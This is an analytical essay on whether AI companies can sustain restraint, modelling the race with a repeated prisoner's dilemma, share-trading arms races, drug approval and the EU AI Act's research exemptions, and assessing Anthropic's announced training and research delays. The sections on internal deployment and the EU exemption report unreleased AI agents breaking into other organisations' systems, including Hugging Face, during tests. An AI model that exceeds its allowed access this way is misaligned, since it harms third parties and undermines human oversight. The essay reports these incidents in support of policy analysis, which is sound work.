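A restriction is stable if no party gains by abandoning it while the others keep to it. A company that keeps its best AI system on research gives up the income that faster uses would bring. This costs it little if its rivals do the same. But if one rival starts selling an agent that acts without waiting for approval, that rival may win customers from all the companies that held back.

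Stability depends heavily on the speed premium, which is what a competitor gains by acting or deploying sooner than its rivals.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study this kind of problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies decide, round after round, whether to hold back or rush. Holding back means using their best systems only for work that people can review in time. The table shows what a company gets in each round, with higher numbers being better:

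| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | R = 3 | 0 |
| The company rushes | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, each company gets a higher payoff by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had rushed.

When the game repeats, restraint can last because the rival can respond. Suppose each company holds back until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gets T once and P from then on, while one that holds back keeps getting R. Holding back pays at least as well if

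w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where w is the weight on the future, meaning how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. With the numbers in the table, w has to be at least 0.5. If T rises from 5 to 9, w has to be at least 0.75.

The weight on the future, w, also depends on how likely a next round is. If a company sees a 30% chance in each round that somebody wins the race for good, w cannot be higher than 0.7. Restraint can then last when the prize, T, is 5 but not when it is 9. A bigger prize can therefore end restraint even if the companies are as patient as before.

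### Detection, penalties and liability

The formula assumes that the rival notices a breach within one round. If it takes k rounds, the condition becomes

wᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T at 5, w has to be at least 0.71 if detection takes two rounds and 0.84 if it takes four. Competitors quickly notice a new product, but they may never learn how a company uses a model internally.

Penalties make rushing less attractive. Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of catching a breach and, if it does, fines the company 8 in the same round. The expected fine is 4, which cuts T from 9 to 5 and brings the threshold back to 0.5. An expected fine above 6 would deter even a company that cared nothing about the future. But if the regulator caught only one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed 60.

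Legal liability for accidents also discourages rushing, but it works poorly for very large accidents. Suppose rushing adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, for an expected damage of $1 billion. A company worth $20 billion cannot pay more than it has, so its expected bill is at most $200 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough.

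This model leaves out a lot:

- A high enough w makes restraint possible, but two companies that expect each other to rush will still both rush.
- A company may mistake a rival's lucky research result for a breach, and start rushing in response.
- Restraint gets harder with more companies. If each has a 90% chance of keeping to the restriction, independently of the others, all of them will do so 81% of the time with two companies but only 35% of the time with ten.
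- The payoffs may be wrong. If rushing is likely to cause a disaster that ruins the company too, T could be lower than R, and a company that understood this would hold back out of self-interest.

### The race for speed in share trading

Competitors will go to great lengths for a very small speed premium, as share trading shows. When the price of S&P 500 futures changes in Chicago, offers to buy or sell related shares elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders try to accept these offers before whoever posted them can cancel.

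Ordinary market data do not show who lost these races, so Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. For the 100 largest companies, they found that:

- each share had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute
- the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second
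- races made up about 22% of the volume traded
- the average race was worth about £2
- six firms won 82% of the races.

At £2 each, the races in all 100 shares were worth only about £107,000 a day. The researchers estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, but they extrapolated from nine weeks in one country, so the figure is only a rough guide. Other investors bear the cost, because traders charge everyone a little more to cover the risk that faster rivals will accept their outdated offers.

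In about a decade, traders went from measuring this race in thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. They paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges' computers. The spending continued even though there were few competitors, because the winner of each race took the whole prize and no rule penalised faster equipment. The comparison with AI has limits, though, since a company that launches an agent a week late can still sell it.

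### Slowing everyone at once

In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a way to end the trading race. They blamed the race on exchanges handling orders one at a time as they arrive, which lets someone profit from being first even when many traders see the same news at once. In their alternative, called a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. A trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of that interval, or one time in 10,000. Otherwise traders have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the market's trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%.

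Some exchanges have tried a smaller remedy called a speed bump, a short delay for incoming orders. IEX, a US exchange, delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay helps because IEX can update the prices of certain waiting orders in the meantime. If it delayed every message equally, including these updates, the fastest trader would still arrive first. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only traders who want to accept an offer, so that whoever posted it has time to cancel. Regulators have not broadly agreed on such measures, and exchanges, which sell fast connections and data, have a reason to resist them.

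A slower market can work for years, but the authority behind it can still abandon it. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used to match orders in batches, most recently every five seconds, and moved to continuous trading in March 2020. Most large exchanges elsewhere already traded continuously. The change does not show that batch matching had failed.

The delay for drug approval is more durable because the law imposes it on every seller. In the United States, a company generally cannot sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed evidence from trials, which often take years. Companies still race to finish their trials, but skipping them would not bring a drug to market sooner. The law also allows patent extensions of up to five years to make up for some of the lost time.

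Regulators can enforce this rule on drug companies because a company earns very little from a drug it cannot sell, but an AI company can gain a great deal from a model it never releases.

### Whether advisers lose to agents

One way to keep people in charge is to let AI systems give advice but not act. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this restriction would not last. A person who has to carry out or approve each step slows the system down, so a competitor that removes the person gets more done. Branwen also expected agents to become more capable than advisers, because a system that can choose its own experiments and data learns more.

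Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. If nothing else changed, removing every wait would make the work five times as fast.

The last waits are also the most tempting to remove. Suppose a task takes 10 hours, with 2 hours of work by the agent and four waits of 2 hours each. Removing one wait cuts the total to 8 hours, which makes the work 1.25 times as fast. When only one wait remains, removing it cuts the total from 4 hours to 2, which doubles the speed. A company that has automated nearly everything else therefore gives up the most speed by keeping its last human check.

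The consumer market has moved in the direction Branwen expected. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots compete with Meta's agent, Muse, and can send e-mail and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. A sent e-mail is hard to take back, so this work is very different from slow tasks that people can review.

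One reply to Branwen is that research may be the most valuable use of the best systems anyway. Companies already use their strongest models for research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. If research is the most valuable use, companies would lose less than it seems by limiting their top models to it.

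Another reply is that companies lose money when they rush. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a careless update. An insurer that expects more claims from autonomous agents can also charge more to cover those agents, which makes rushing less profitable even before an accident. This works best for losses that insurers can estimate from past claims, but the newest agents have few.

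Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good safety practices attract staff. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei admits that competition also pushes companies away from such practices.

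This evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from a reputation for safety. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance. Recruits and customers also cannot reward restraint they do not see, so these pressures probably affect published policies more than daily use inside a company.

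### What a race does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster.

The result also depends on enmity, written e, which measures how much a team minds losing to the other. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster.

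Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team gets an average of s(1 − e) by staying behind. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then roughly its average payoff. It stays behind as long as

s ≤ d/e

so d/e is the most safety the leader can afford, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60%. With a lead of 0.5 and half enmity, the leader can afford complete safety.

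Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also increase the danger, as can knowing more about who is ahead. Suppose there are two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67% because teams that know the race is close cut safety sharply.

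In the repeated game, restraint lasts longer when companies can detect a breach. This is compatible with the earlier result, which seems to point the other way, because that result concerns how capable rivals are rather than whether they keep to a rule. Inspectors could therefore announce that a company has kept to a restriction without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

The model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that nothing after the race matters. Companies are less tempted to cut safety if several of them can succeed or if they can recover from a setback.

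### Why AI research is a special case

Research on AI can wait for review, but it also speeds up development of the next system, so a company that waits falls behind one that does not. Restricting the best models to research would therefore still allow their use in the work where speed is perhaps the greatest advantage.

Suppose a company takes six months to develop its first model, and using each model for research cuts the development time of the next by 20%. It would develop four models in about 18 months, while a rival that did not use its models this way would need 24. These figures are invented, but AI companies expect an effect of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues quote one prediction that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Companies that believe this see a high T and a real chance that the game will end soon, the two conditions that make restraint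 hardest in the repeated game.

Competitors may not have long to agree on a rule. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI agents will be developing their own successors without human direction or approval.

### Anthropic's two delays

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced two delays at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

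Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic will not use each model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei described this as an experiment and proposed a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend.

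The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research speeds up | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
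| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The training delay gains so little partly because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting period directly slows the use of AI to build better AI, and applies to each new model. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Lifland stresses that the results for this wait are very uncertain, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

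The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gets a similar order of magnitude. If humanity loses control after six more generations of models, and nothing useful happens during the waits, six 14-day waits gain 84 days. Häggström objects that Amodei wants longer waits but will not adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its rivals do.

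The repeated game helps explain Amodei's position. A company that holds back alone gets the worst payoff, so it is likely to choose delays that would not put it far behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström objects that the payoffs in such a calculation are wrong because they leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe.

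Anthropic's earlier promises also suggest that restraint by one company is fragile. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause when it revised its safety policy, although it did not weaken its existing safeguards. GovAI initially worried that dropping the commitment made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. In the policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry because, it says, any single developer has limitations. The 14-day wait is likewise voluntary, and Anthropic could end the experiment if a rival pulled ahead.

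### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop releasing the most capable models and use them only internally. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources about this debate. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest models are safe to release, and that some want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

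Using powerful AI only internally, which might seem to keep it on slow tasks, protects the public from some misuse. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, unreleased models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during a test that nobody needed to finish quickly.

Internal-only use could also make the race worse. A company that cannot earn money by selling its best model has more reason to use it to build the next one. Competitors and customers would see less of what the model can do, and outsiders would have fewer chances to report its faults. People outside the company would need another way to check how it uses its strongest models.

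### The EU's exemption for research

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops one of the most powerful models has to work out what harm it could do and take steps to limit it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate suspected failures and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Whether this covers work on unreleased models depends on two exemptions, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out:

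- Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

After the summer's break-ins, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Their case is reasonable, because the agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

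Other experts read the exemptions more narrowly. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that the exception for scientific research is narrow. A model that ran experiments but also wrote the company's ordinary software would not seem to have research as its "sole purpose". Apollo Research adds that once a company builds a general-purpose model into an internal system, Recital 97 of the Act treats the model as being on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the law, and notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

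The Commission may soon test these readings. It is preparing formal investigations that could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

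If the exemptions are read broadly, a company will be able to avoid the duties that come with releasing a model by keeping the model for AI research. This would favour the use with the largest speed premium and the least outside scrutiny. Even if the exemptions are read narrowly, the fine may be too small to deter companies. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion, which it might accept in return for a lasting lead in AI.

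### Which conditions for stability hold in late 2026

A restriction to slow tasks is most likely to last if the speed premium is small, few parties have to agree, each can see how the others use their systems, and breaches bring penalties that somebody can enforce. The table compares the position of the leading companies with that of states:

| Condition | Leading US companies | The United States and China |
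|---|---|---|
| Small speed premium | No, above all in AI research | No, since AI also promises military advantages |
| Few parties | Mostly, since only a few companies are close to the front | Yes for the most advanced models |
| Visible use | Partly, through voluntary disclosure and some outside evaluators | Mostly no |
| Enforceable penalties | Partly, but the EU's power over internal research is in dispute | No |

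Among companies, visibility is probably the easiest condition to improve. Amodei's plan begins with "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly the same access as employees who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Bank regulators already do something similar by placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has called for similar steps across the industry. The evaluators could check that nobody used a new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days, which competitors could not find out for themselves.

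Companies also need the government's help to agree on a common pace. Amodei writes that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A compulsory waiting period would avoid much of this problem. Like drug approval, it would delay every company subject to the same law, so none of them would fall behind the others by obeying it.

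No such law binds both the United States and China. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may prevent misunderstandings but does not show either side how the other uses its models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as putting the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

That lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone without losing it. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would probably fit within it, since Lifland expects such a period to delay the main milestones by 2 to 5 months. But in his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Delays that long would require China to slow down too, either by agreement or because export controls deprived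 it of advanced chips.
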